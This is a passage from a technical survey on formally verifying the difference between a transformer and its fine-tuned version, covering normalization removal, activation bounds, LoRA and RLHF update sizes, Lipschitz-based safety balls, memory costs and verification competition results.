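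In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) applied the method to a model built for proofs. The model is the size of the smallest GPT-2 but uses sparsemax attention and LeakyReLU, a ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. It has 25 normalizations, two in each of its twelve blocks and one at the end. After 5,000 training steps, Somani had replaced all of them with fixed linear maps and merged these into the neighbouring weight matrices. The loss rose by only 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. This final loss was 0.0716 higher than that of an ordinary GPT-2 trained in the same way, and most of the difference came from sparsemax.

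Removing the final normalization makes the last step of a proof exact, because each output score is then a linear function of the last token vector. If two models have the same output matrix, the difference in a score is a fixed weighted sum of the differences in that vector. But the query-key products remain, and Somani identifies them as the main obstacle at this size.

Another approach replaces normalization with a function that acts on each entry separately. Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, computes tanh(αx) for each entry x with a learned number α. The slope of tanh is between 0 and 1, so for positive α the change in an entry after this step lies between 0 and α times the change before it, regardless of the other entries or their spread. Verifiers already have relaxations for tanh, and *STR-Cert* encloses it between two straight lines whose slopes depend on the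 ends of the input range. The differential rule for tanh in boundlab would also apply. But α has to be learned along with the other weights, so this approach also produces a different model.

None of this work shows a current large model running without normalization. The largest of these converted models has 1.5 billion parameters, and Baroni and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers still trained state-of-the-art language models with normalization. They found that the fine-tuning data needed grows more slowly than the number of parameters, which makes larger conversions plausible. However, the procedure needed considerable tuning for the larger models, and some training runs failed.

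When comparing two models, it would be better to remove normalization from the reference model once and then fine-tune the converted version, so that the LoRA update is the only difference between them. Removing normalization separately from f1 and f2 would put both through hundreds of training steps that alter all their weights, and the resulting differences could be much larger than the update that the proof is about. However, converting first would require the developer to plan for verification before fine-tuning.

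### Gated and smooth activations

The feed-forward part of GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth curve that stays close to the ReLU. Llama and many other recent models use a gated design called SwiGLU:

SwiGLU(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where SiLU(z) = z·σ(z)

and σ is the sigmoid function. One matrix produces the gates, a second produces the values they multiply, and a third returns the result to the original width.

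Smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU are not much harder to handle than ReLU. The ReLU rule for two unstable neurons relies on a slope between 0 and 1. The slope of GELU lies between about -0.13 and 1.13, and that of SiLU between about -0.10 and 1.10. If the input to a GELU changes by d, the output changes by between about -0.13d and 1.13d. The slopes can be negative because both curves dip slightly below zero before levelling off. When both inputs are known to lie in a narrow range, the verifier can get a tighter result by using the extreme slopes within that range. As with products, splitting reduces the slack but cannot remove it.

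For a single model, Zhang and colleagues bound each GELU with either a quadratic or a linear relaxation. Somani found that replacing GELU with LeakyReLU in the sparsemax model barely changed the loss, from 3.1973 to 3.1969. Developers who train a model from scratch could therefore choose a piecewise-linear activation with little effect on the loss, but this does not help with existing models.

A gated activation multiplies two factors that both depend on the input, as an attention score does. The planes of Shi and colleagues, the blended planes of Liu and colleagues, and the identity for the difference between two products all apply to it directly. For example, suppose the gate and the value both lie between -3 and 3 in each model and differ by at most 0.01 between the models. Each product lies between -9 and 9, so bounding the two products independently allows a difference of ±18. The identity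 gives a bound of ±(3 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.01) = ±0.06, which is 300 times tighter.

A gated layer is easier to verify than attention in one respect, because each gate multiplies a single value, whereas an attention score sums dozens of products. But a SiLU gate, unlike an LSTM gate, has no upper limit, so it can magnify a change in the value it multiplies. W_down then sums thousands of these products for each output entry, which makes shared variables especially important.

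### Residual additions

A residual addition needs no relaxation. Let F1 and F2 be the same branch of a block in the two models, for example the attention part together with its normalization. If x1 and x2 are the incoming vectors, the change after the addition is

(x1 + F1(x1)) − (x2 + F2(x2)) = (x1 − x2) + (F1(x1) − F2(x2)).

A differential zonotope computes the residual addition exactly by adding the coefficients of each shared variable. Suppose an entry has changed by 0.1ε₁, with ε₁ between −1 and 1, and the branch partly cancels this with a change of −0.05ε₁. The sum is 0.05ε₁, at most 0.05 in size. Separate intervals would give a bound of 0.15, because they allow the two changes to have the same sign.

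In GPT-2, each normalization is inside a residual branch, so the incoming change also has a path around all the nonlinear operations from the first block to the final normalization. Relaxations in the branches can add slack to the change on this path but never replace it with a looser enclosure. In a plain ReLU network, the entire change goes through a new relaxation in every layer. BERT and the original transformer normalize after each addition, so the change has no path around their normalizations.

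The change can still grow even though the additions are exact. Suppose that a branch magnifies the incoming change by at most a factor L and that its own weight update adds at most 0.01. Each addition then multiplies the limit on the change by 1 + L and adds 0.01. After the 24 residual additions in the smallest GPT-2, the limit is about 0.27 if L is 0.01, about 0.89 if L is 0.1, and nearly 168,000 if L is 1. A large spread helps keep L small because the normalization at the start of each branch divides the incoming change by the spread.

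## What the size and rank of a LoRA or RLHF update allow one to prove

The example with 24 residual additions assumed that the weight update in each branch adds at most 0.01 to the change. In a real comparison, the verifier has both sets of weights and can calculate this amount from the term (W1 − W2)y in the linear rule. The rank of the update determines how much computation this takes, and the size of the update limits how large the amount can be.

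### A change in sixteen directions

Suppose a developer trains a rank-16 LoRA update BA for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. The matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 131,072. Since W1 − W2 equals −BA, the verifier can compute (W1 − W2)y by multiplying y by A, which gives 16 numbers, and then multiplying these by −B. This takes 128 times fewer multiplications than using the full matrix. Every change that the layer introduces is a combination of the 16 columns of B.

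These 16 numbers can also give a much tighter bound than the size of the update. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For a rank-1 update with spectral norm 0.1 and a normalized vector y with 4,096 entries and length about 64, the norm alone limits the change to a length of 6.4. The change is that large only if y points along the single row of A. A vector in a random direction has a component of about 1 along that row, so the change is about 0.1. If the verifier can prove that this component stays near 1 throughout the input region, it can use a bound near 0.1.

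Low rank also helps with attention scores. Suppose the update affects only the queries in the first block, and each head uses 128 coordinates. Let Bₕ be the 128 rows of B that belong to one head. Before scaling, a score changes by

(q1 − q2)·k1 = −(Ay)·(Bₕᵀk1).

Both vectors on the right have 16 entries, so the verifier has to relax 16 products per score instead of 128.

The softmax removes this advantage because it changes the weights on the value vectors, and the resulting change in the head's output can point in directions unrelated to B. Activation functions have a similar effect. Suppose an update raises the inputs of two ReLUs by the same amount t, so every change lies along the direction (1, 1). The change after the ReLUs is (t, t) where both neurons are active, and (t, 0) or (0, t) where only one is. An input region may contain all these cases, and the resulting changes together span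 the whole plane. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a change along one direction can spread into thousands of directions.

At the next linear layer, the verifier has to multiply this change by the full reference weights, in the term W1(x − y). The LoRA term still takes little computation there, but W1(x − y) takes 128 times as much. The verifier can skip that computation only in layers where x − y is still exactly zero. If a developer updates only the last four of 32 blocks, the first 28 produce identical vectors in both models.

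### How large other updates are

Full fine-tuning does not limit the rank of the update in advance. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured the updates in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. In seven pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the *Frobenius norm* of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was 1 to 13 per cent of that of the weights.

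The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model has public checkpoints for each stage of training after the base model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed the weights by 9.8 per cent. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO and the final stage of reinforcement learning each changed the weights by less than 0.5 per cent.

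The table compares these updates with the changes in the ReLU experiments. The figures for rounding and pruning are calculations based on the assumptions that the 16-bit format was ordinary half precision, that the developers removed the smallest weights, and that the weights were normally distributed. They do not account for any retraining.

| Change | Size relative to the weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|
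| Rounding from 32 to 16 bits | at most 0.05% | calculated |
| OLMo 2, DPO or reinforcement-learning stage | under 0.5% | measured |
| Base model to instruction-tuned model | 1–13% | measured |
| Pruning the smallest 21% of weights | about 7% | calculated |
| Pruning the smallest 51% of weights | about 28% | calculated |
| Base model to code or mathematics specialist | about as large as the weights | measured |

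By this measure, instruction tuning resembles the pruned and retrained networks, for which VeryDiff proved only 15 per cent of properties. The later OLMo 2 stages are closer to the rounding test, in which ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties. If RLHF updates are similarly small, the best reference model for a proof about an RLHF-tuned model is the checkpoint from just before RLHF, rather than the base model.

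The developer also has to make sure that the reference model is the updated model's ancestor, because tracking the difference between unrelated models has no benefit. Altaf found that the supervised version of OLMo 2 was unrelated to the main release of the base model, with a cosine similarity of 0.00 between their weights. A separately published checkpoint had a similarity of 0.995 and was probably the starting point.

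Almost all of these updates have nearly full rank, but they act much more strongly in a few directions than in the rest. Altaf measures this with the *stable rank*, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. For Qwen3-8B, it averages 8.2 per cent of the maximum rank, compared with 37.3 per cent for random matrices of the same shapes. For a given Frobenius norm, a lower stable rank means a larger worst-case effect, so the real update can lengthen some vector about twice as much as a random one can.

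A verifier might treat the update's strongest directions like a LoRA update and bound the norm of the rest, but the long tail of weak directions makes this less attractive. In one of Altaf's own fine-tuning runs, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it took 54 per cent of the directions to account for 90 per cent of the update's squared size.

### Sparse updates and number formats

Reinforcement learning can also leave many weights exactly as they were. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, in which it included DPO and similar methods. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights had not changed, compared with only 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

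Later work attributes much of this sparsity to rounding in BF16, the 16-bit format in which language models commonly store their weights. BF16 has 8 significant bits, so a change to a weight w is lost if it is smaller than about |w|/256. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, objected that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the gaps between BF16 numbers depend on their size. They tested for exact equality instead, mostly on newer models, and found 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate, which pushes more changes above the rounding threshold, largely removed the sparsity.

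The effect is even stronger in a single training step. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 per cent of weights receive a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 per cent keep the same BF16 value. Training programs usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes can accumulate. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found that 0.6 per cent of the BF16 weights in a 30-billion-parameter model changed from one synchronization to the next, compared with 99.5 per cent of the 32-bit copies. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, because larger changes also keep occurring in the same parts of the weight matrices during training.

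A bound uses the weights as stored, so if both models run in BF16, every unchanged weight contributes exactly zero to W1 − W2, regardless of why it didn't change. A proof about the BF16 models would not carry over to the 32-bit copies, where almost every weight differs.

The practical gain from sparsity is modest. If 80 per cent of the entries in W1 − W2 are zero, the term containing that difference needs a fifth of the multiplications, but the term W1(x − y) stays dense. The changes are also scattered, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates to individual matrices had 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of full rank. Sparsity therefore does not confine the change to a few directions the way LoRA does.

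Rounding can also raise the rank of a LoRA update. If a developer adds BA to W and stores the sum in BF16, the difference between the stored matrix and W no longer has rank 16. Keeping B and A as separate matrices avoids this.

### Why size is not enough

An experiment by Altaf limits what can be proved from the size of an update alone. Altaf took the base version of Qwen3-0.6B and gave each attention and feed-forward matrix a random update with the same Frobenius norm as the real update to that matrix. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5 per cent to 4.1 per cent in one trial and 4.8 per cent in another. With the real update, the base model becomes a working assistant and scores 64.5 per cent.

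A theorem that bounds the change in outputs by ε for every update of this size must also cover the random updates, so ε must be large enough to allow the collapse in accuracy. A tighter relaxation can't help, because the random updates really do cause that collapse. Including the rank wouldn't help either. Altaf also built an update with random directions but the same *singular values* (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions) as the real one, and therefore the same rank, and accuracy was 5.8 per cent. A useful proof about an update this large has to use the actual entries of the weight matrices, as the linear rule does.

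The singular values of the full weight matrices are no more informative. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, found that the pattern of singular values hardly changed between training stages in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, is therefore almost the same in f1 and f2. But matrices with identical singular values can produce very different outputs. For example, a 90-degree rotation has the same singular values as the identity matrix, but for the same input their outputs are at right angles.

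### Multiplying Lipschitz constants

The simplest proof based on the size of the update multiplies *Lipschitz constants*. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. For a linear layer, it is the spectral norm of the weight matrix.

Let eₖ be the most that the update to block k can change that block's output when both versions of the block receive the same vector. If the branches of block j in the reference model add at most Lⱼ times the incoming difference, the whole block magnifies it by at most 1 + Lⱼ, as in the example with 24 residual additions. After the last block, the two models' vectors differ by at most

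Σₖ eₖ · Πⱼ₍ⱼ>ₖ₎ (1 + Lⱼ).

The formula multiplies the change that each block introduces by the factors of all later blocks. The constants Lⱼ come from the reference model, so a developer could calculate them once and reuse them for many updates, as long as they hold for the vectors in both models.

The product grows quickly with depth. Over 32 blocks, it is 1.1³², or about 21, if every L is 0.1, and 2³², or about 4 billion, if every L is 1. The product can be exact. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, give the example of a branch that returns its input unchanged. Adding that output to the residual path doubles every difference, so 32 such blocks magnify it 4 billion times. In most networks, however, successive blocks magnify different directions most, so the product overestimates the growth.

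*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that no finite L holds for all inputs to ordinary dot-product attention. For example, suppose each token is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and the three tokens are t, c and −c. At t = 0, all the scores for the first token are zero, so it attends equally to all three tokens. A slight increase in t raises its score for c and lowers its score for −c. Its output then changes by (2c² + 1)/3 times the increase in t. That factor is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100, and it grows without limit as c increases.

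Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant once its inputs are bounded. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives several bounds on this constant, which grow with the length of the text and the size of the vectors. Normalizing before attention limits the length of every vector that enters it, to at most 64 for vectors with 4,096 entries if the learned gains are 1. But the normalization may magnify a change about 316-fold when the spread of a vector's entries is near zero, so a constant that covers every possible input is finite but very large.

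For a small input region, the verifier can use the ranges it has already proved for the spread, the queries, the keys and the values. Even then, L can easily exceed 1. In the earlier worked example, one head turned changes of 0.01 into a change of up to 0.17.

### A ball of accepted updates

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, applied a Lipschitz bound directly to the parameters. The method defines a ball around a safe model and accepts every update that stays inside it. Let θ₀ be the safe model's parameters, and let m be its safety margin, meaning how far some measure of safety is from its permitted limit. Let L be the most that this measure can change per unit of distance in parameter space. The method accepts a model with parameters θ if

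‖θ − θ₀‖ < r, where r = m/L.

The measure changes by at most L‖θ − θ₀‖, which is less than m, so it can't reach the limit. Checking this takes very little compute because it only needs the distance between two lists of parameters. The proof is valid only if m and L are correct.

Scrivens tested the idea on the smallest GPT-2, with rank-4 LoRA updates to the query, key and value matrices in all 12 blocks, for a total of 147,456 trainable parameters. After 30 training steps on Wikipedia text, the model had a *perplexity* of 16.3 on held-out text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Scrivens defined a model as safe if its perplexity stayed below 32.6, twice the fine-tuned value, so the margin was 16.3.

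To estimate L, Scrivens moved the parameters in 100 random directions, measured the effect on perplexity, and applied a safety factor of five. Dividing the margin by the resulting estimate, 0.168, gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector. All 50 random updates inside this ball were safe, as were 92 of the 100 outside it.

The reported acceptance rate of 0.352 matches the share of safe updates that lay inside the ball (50 out of 142). The rate therefore depends on how many test updates Scrivens placed inside and outside the ball, and it does not predict how many real training steps the ball would accept.

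The estimate of L is the weakest part, because random directions are unlikely to be close to the steepest one. In a space with 147,456 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of about 1/384 along any given direction. Suppose perplexity rose at a constant rate along one direction and did not depend on the others. The highest slope measured by 100 random probes would then be about 1/140 of the true slope, and multiplying it by five would still leave the estimate about 28 times too low. Training follows the gradient, so it is much more likely than a random probe to move in a steep direction.

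If L were 0.168, no model within a distance of 97 from the centre could be unsafe. The eight unsafe models in the tests outside the ball were more than 1.5 radii (about 3.8) from the centre. If any of them was closer than 97, this value of L is wrong.

Scrivens also derives a formula for L from the weights, which would remove the need to estimate it. Using this formula, Scrivens reports a radius of 0.00018 for GPT-2, enough for 3.5 training steps, and 0.00011 for a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, enough for 2.3 steps. But the full derivation multiplies each block's constant by the constants of all later blocks, whereas the published radii match a margin of 0.3 divided by the plain sum of the blocks' constants. If each later block could double a change, the constant for the first of GPT-2's 12 blocks would be 2,048 times larger. The final formula also drops the squared length of the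 normalized vector, which appears one step earlier in the derivation and can reach 768 in GPT-2 if the gains are 1.

The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), proves constants only for much smaller systems. These are recurrent networks that steer a simulated robot past obstacles, and the proofs cover a fixed list of start and target positions. For a network with 240 parameters, the proved constant is 141 and the estimated one is 11. For the largest network, with 17,408 parameters, the proved constant is 6,533, the estimated one is 8.5, and the proved radius is only 0.00003.

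The paper also fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-4 updates to the query and value matrices, about 1.26 million parameters. Whenever a training step left the current ball, which had a radius of 0.011, the program tested the model on ten adversarial prompts and started a new ball from there. Of the 200 steps, 158 (79 per cent) stayed inside the current ball and needed no test. The other 42 all passed the test.

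With 50 prompts instead of ten, the balls accepted 151 steps, and 20 of the 49 tested models failed. Scrivens presents this as evidence that the method works with any safety test. But the method saves work by skipping the prompts for the 151 accepted models, so the experiment does not show how many of those would have failed.

The safety margin also appears to be discontinuous. Its final value with 50 prompts was 0.98, which suggests that it is the share of prompts the model passes. A tiny change in the weights can turn a pass into a failure and make that share jump, so no Lipschitz constant can bound it. A proof would need a continuous measure, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens.

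Scrivens states that the guarantee for language models depends on estimated constants and calls computing proved constants the main open problem. Even with a proved constant, the GPT-2 ball would cover many updates but only one fixed set of texts. For a single finished update, a developer can measure perplexity on those texts. A change bound is useful because it covers inputs that nobody has tested.

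### Training with a limit on the norm

Developers can also train a model to keep its Lipschitz constant small. Newhouse and colleagues did this for transformers with 145 million parameters by limiting the spectral norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They removed layer normalization and divided attention scores by d instead of √d. They also replaced each residual addition with a weighted average of the input and the branch, which keeps the constant at 1 if the branch's constant is 1. The table gives each model's next-token accuracy.

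| Limit on the weight norms | Proved Lipschitz constant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| none (ordinary model) | none | 39.4% |

The model with the useful constant loses almost half the accuracy. The one that matches the ordinary model needed four times as much training text, and its constant is too large to prove anything, though the true constant may be far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

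The method worked well at a much smaller scale. A model with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, had a proved Lipschitz constant below 2 and predicted 60 per cent of tokens correctly. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

These limits apply to the complete weights and would require training a new model from scratch. For an existing model, a developer could instead limit just the update. With LoRA, it takes little compute to calculate the spectral norm of BA exactly and shrink B whenever the norm exceeds a chosen limit. The choice of optimizer can also limit the update. Newhouse and colleagues note that Muon, a recent optimizer, takes steps whose spectral norm cannot exceed the learning rate, provided that one of its internal approximations stays within bounds. Without weight decay, 1,000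 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 could then change a square matrix by at most 0.01 in spectral norm.

A moderate limit on the size of the update may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Altaf scaled the update of Qwen3-0.6B to about three quarters of its original size, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.3 to 65.8 per cent. With the update scaled to roughly two thirds, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 25.9 to 22.9 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

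But a proof that multiplies Lipschitz constants would need a much stricter limit. Suppose the final vectors of two 32-block models may differ by at most 0.1. If every L is 0.1, the update may change each block's output by at most 0.0005. If every L is 1, the limit is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, because the proof allows for a change growing by a factor of billions. Shrinking an update by a quarter reduces the change it introduces in each block by only roughly a quarter, which is far too little to offset that growth.

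## Memory, computation and rounding error at billions of parameters

Multiplying one Lipschitz constant per block takes almost no memory. Zonotopes usually give much tighter bounds but need far more storage, because they have a coefficient for each shared variable in every activation.

### The memory for one comparison

The smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion parameters, 32 blocks, token vectors of 4,096 numbers and a feed-forward width of 11,008. For a text of 100 tokens, it holds 100 × 4,096 = 409,600 activations between two blocks. If the input region lets all 4,096 entries of one token's embedding vary independently, a zonotope for these activations has about 1.7 billion coefficients, which take up 6.7 GB at four bytes each. The three zonotopes of a differential verifier therefore need about 20 GB. The largest GPU that Ladner and colleagues offered to competitors in VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 GB.

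Relaxations need far more memory. A ReLU adds a generator only if it is unstable, but the SiLU in a gated feed-forward layer is not linear on any interval, so each unit whose input varies adds at least one generator. One block has 100 × 11,008 = 1,100,800 such units.

| Stored for all 100 tokens | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One interval per activation | 819,200 | 3.3 MB |
| 4,096 input generators | 1.7 billion | 6.7 GB |
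| One generator per feed-forward unit, one block | 451 billion | 1.8 TB |
| One generator per feed-forward unit, 32 blocks | 14.4 trillion | 58 TB |

These figures are for one zonotope. In a differential verifier, each pair of units can add three generators, and the zonotope for the difference may depend on all of them. The total for one block then rises to about 9 TB, even if the verifier stores no columns of zeros, and products and attention scores add to that.

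Memory use also depends on the position of the varying word. In a left-to-right model, a generator that arises at one token never reaches the tokens before it, which roughly halves the two largest figures in the table when the first word varies. If only the last word varies, all the other vectors are fixed in both models, and the verifier tracks only one vector. The input generators then take 67 MB instead of 6.7 GB, and the feed-forward generators from all 32 blocks take 5.8 GB instead of 58 TB. A proof about a change to the last word could therefore fit on one GPU, whereas a proof about the same change to the first word would need a large cluster.

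Computation grows more slowly. A linear layer processes each generator as it would another input text, and running the model on 100 tokens takes about 1.4 trillion operations. On a processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second, 4,096 generators take about a minute. If every feed-forward unit adds a new generator, one zonotope takes about three days, and the three zonotopes of a differential verifier take about two weeks.

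### Merging, recomputing and distributing

A verifier can save memory by merging generators. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the trade-off: fewer generators make the analysis faster but less precise. One design, in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021), adds a box to the zonotope:

a + Aν + diag(b)η, with every entry of ν and η between -1 and 1.

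Here a is the centre and A holds the ordinary generators. The vector b gives each activation its own independent error. For the 7-billion-parameter model, b takes only 1.6 MB. The verifier can move a generator into the box by adding the absolute values of its coefficients to b.

Merging generators into a box loses the cancellation between their shifts. Suppose one generator shifts all 4,096 entries of a vector by 0.01ε, and the next neuron has a weight of 1 for half of them and -1 for the other half. The shifts cancel exactly. If the verifier has moved the generator into the box, it has to allow each entry to shift separately, and the neuron's value can change by up to 41. The box errors also become ordinary generators again at the next linear layer, so the verifier has to merge again in every block.

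A differential verifier can choose which zonotopes lose precision when it merges generators. In the linear rule, the zonotope of f2 enters the difference only through the term (W1 − W2)y, so if the update is small, slack from merging generators in f2 has little direct effect on the change bound. It can still loosen the bound indirectly, because wider ranges in f1 and f2 make the relaxations of the difference looser. Slack in the differential zonotope itself is multiplied by the full weights W1. It would therefore make sense to merge heavily in the two models' zonotopes and sparingly in the differential zonotope. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works on a transformer.

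CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN, avoids storing generators by working backward. It starts with one output quantity, such as the difference between two tokens' scores, and expresses it as a linear formula in the previous layer's activations. It then replaces those activations with their own linear bounds and repeats this until the formula contains only the inputs. At any point it needs to store one coefficient per activation, which takes 1.6 MB between blocks.

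However, CROWN needs the range of a curved function's input before it can relax the function. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* explains that CROWN usually finds this range by treating the intermediate layer as an output and running a further backward pass. The feed-forward units in 32 blocks would need about 35 million such passes, each going through half the model on average. These passes would take about 25 quintillion operations, or three days, the same as one zonotope. The times are similar because both methods calculate how strongly each part of the network affects the parts after it. Unlike a zonotope, which stores these numbers for later use, CROWN calculates them in batches and discards them.

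Splitting the work across processors loses no precision. Each processor can take some of the generators and carry them through the linear layers independently. At a nonlinear function, the processors add up their shares of each activation's range, exchanging only a few megabytes. Storing the 58 TB would take about 720 processors with 80 GB of memory each, and a full differential comparison would take about 3,600. That is expensive, but large AI companies have clusters of this size, so memory alone does not make the computation impossible.

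### What has fitted, and what has been proved

Running out of memory and returning a useless bound are separate failures. A verifier that keeps only one interval per activation needs 3.3 MB for the whole text, so it could process the 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop. It would finish quickly, but its bounds would be too loose to prove anything of interest. More memory can't tighten a bound that is loose because of the relaxations.

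The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties on a 24 GB GPU. Some of these properties let a single pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary. So sound proofs exist for models with more than 100 million parameters. But VGG16 uses convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values), with no attention.

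The competition's main transformer benchmark uses two vision transformers that are about 2,000 times smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. They divide a 32-by-32-pixel image into 4 or 16 patches, which serve as tokens. The designers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which divides by fixed numbers once training has finished. Each colour value may change by up to 1/255, and a verifier has 100 seconds to prove that the label stays the same. The designers left out images for which a simple verifier succeeds or an attack finds a counterexample.

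α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 remaining cases. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, proved 111. A third tool, PyRAT, proved 70. These models are far too small for their weights to fill a GPU, so the 77 cases that α,β-CROWN left open point to loose bounds or lack of time, or to statements that are false.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, but there is reason for caution because the benchmark has almost no known counterexamples and, as its designers acknowledge, is poor at exposing false proofs. On other benchmarks, the organizers penalized ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. On a set of ordinary image classifiers, ACT proved only 35 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. False proofs have appeared in published results before. For one network with sigmoid activations, an earlier verifier was reported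 to have proved 96 of 100 cases, although an attack had found counterexamples for 8 of the 100 images.

Verifiers can handle larger networks when very few inputs vary. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition combines an image generator with a network that judges the generated image. Its networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some are vision transformers, but they take only five numbers as input. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 cases, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. With so few inputs, a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces. For the 7-billion-parameter model, having five input variables would also reduce the memory for the input generators from 6.7 GB to 8 MB, though the relaxations would still add more generators.

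Language models have been harder to verify. BuFFeT's largest targets were six-layer classifiers and versions of TinyBERT, and the models in the softmax corner search had a single block. Zhang and colleagues analysed the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, but their sound results concern attention patterns in its first layer. Researchers have begun to target larger models directly. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), in which Duong, Le and Nguyen work on representing sets of activations in large GPT models.

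VNN-COMP grew from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven in 2026, but its transformer benchmark still dates from 2023. The new file format for properties, introduced in 2026, can refer to several networks at once. The rules would now allow a differential verification benchmark that compares a transformer with its fine-tuned version.

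### Why splitting helps less with smooth functions

Branch and bound removes the slack of a ReLU with one split, but it only reduces the slack of a smooth function. For x² with x between -1 and 1, the best pair of parallel lines leaves a gap of 1. Halving the range reduces the gap to 1/4 on each side, and halving it again reduces the gap to 1/16. The slack of a product shrinks more slowly, by half each time the verifier halves the range of one factor.

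GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that splits general nonlinear functions, splits the range of an activation, so a single split can tighten the bounds on every operation that uses this activation. For example, splitting the range of one query entry tightens the bounds on its products with the keys of all the tokens. To choose where to split, GenBaB calculates in advance which point leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower bounds for each type of function and range, and stores these points in a table. Preparing this table for a vision transformer takes about 12 minutes, once per model.

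The following table shows results on four small vision transformers, again with a change of 1/255 in each colour value. The time limit was 300 seconds per case. The designers had removed images that a basic version of CROWN could handle and images with known counterexamples.

| Layers, heads | Cases | DeepT | α,β-CROWN, no splits | ReLU splits only | All splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
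| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting helps greatly, but almost all of the benefit comes from splitting the ReLUs in the feed-forward layers. Also splitting products, exponentials and divisions adds only one or two proofs per model. Llama-style models have no ReLUs, so a verifier would lose the splits that helped most here.

Results on other networks without ReLUs are mixed. On two LSTMs, which contain products as well as smooth activations, splitting raised the number of proofs from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14, out of 100 cases each. It helped much more on small networks with GELU activations, though less as the networks became wider. The number of proofs rose from 44 to 82 out of 100 with four layers of 100 neurons, but only from 27 to 39 with 500 neurons per layer. GELU alone therefore does not prevent branch and bound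 from helping, at least in networks this small.

The problem is much worse at scale. For a 100-token text, the attention scores of the 7-billion-parameter model contain about 660 million products. Splitting the ranges of just 20 activations in two, in every combination, produces about a million cases. In a ReLU network, those splits would let the verifier treat 20 neurons exactly, whereas in the transformer they would only halve the ranges of 20 activations and leave the rest unchanged.

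Each case also has to run quickly. After a split, α,β-CROWN therefore recalculates the range of only the activation it has just split, not those of the other intermediate activations. A case then takes one backward pass, about 0.014 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model on the processor assumed above, so a million cases take about four hours. But the later relaxations keep the loose ranges from the start. Recalculating all of these ranges would tighten them but take about three days per case.

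Differential verification starts with tighter bounds, but splitting activations tightens them just as slowly as in ordinary verification. Each split improves only the products that contain the split activation, whereas a better relaxation improves every product. Better relaxations are therefore more promising for large transformers.

### Proofs about real numbers, models in 16 bits

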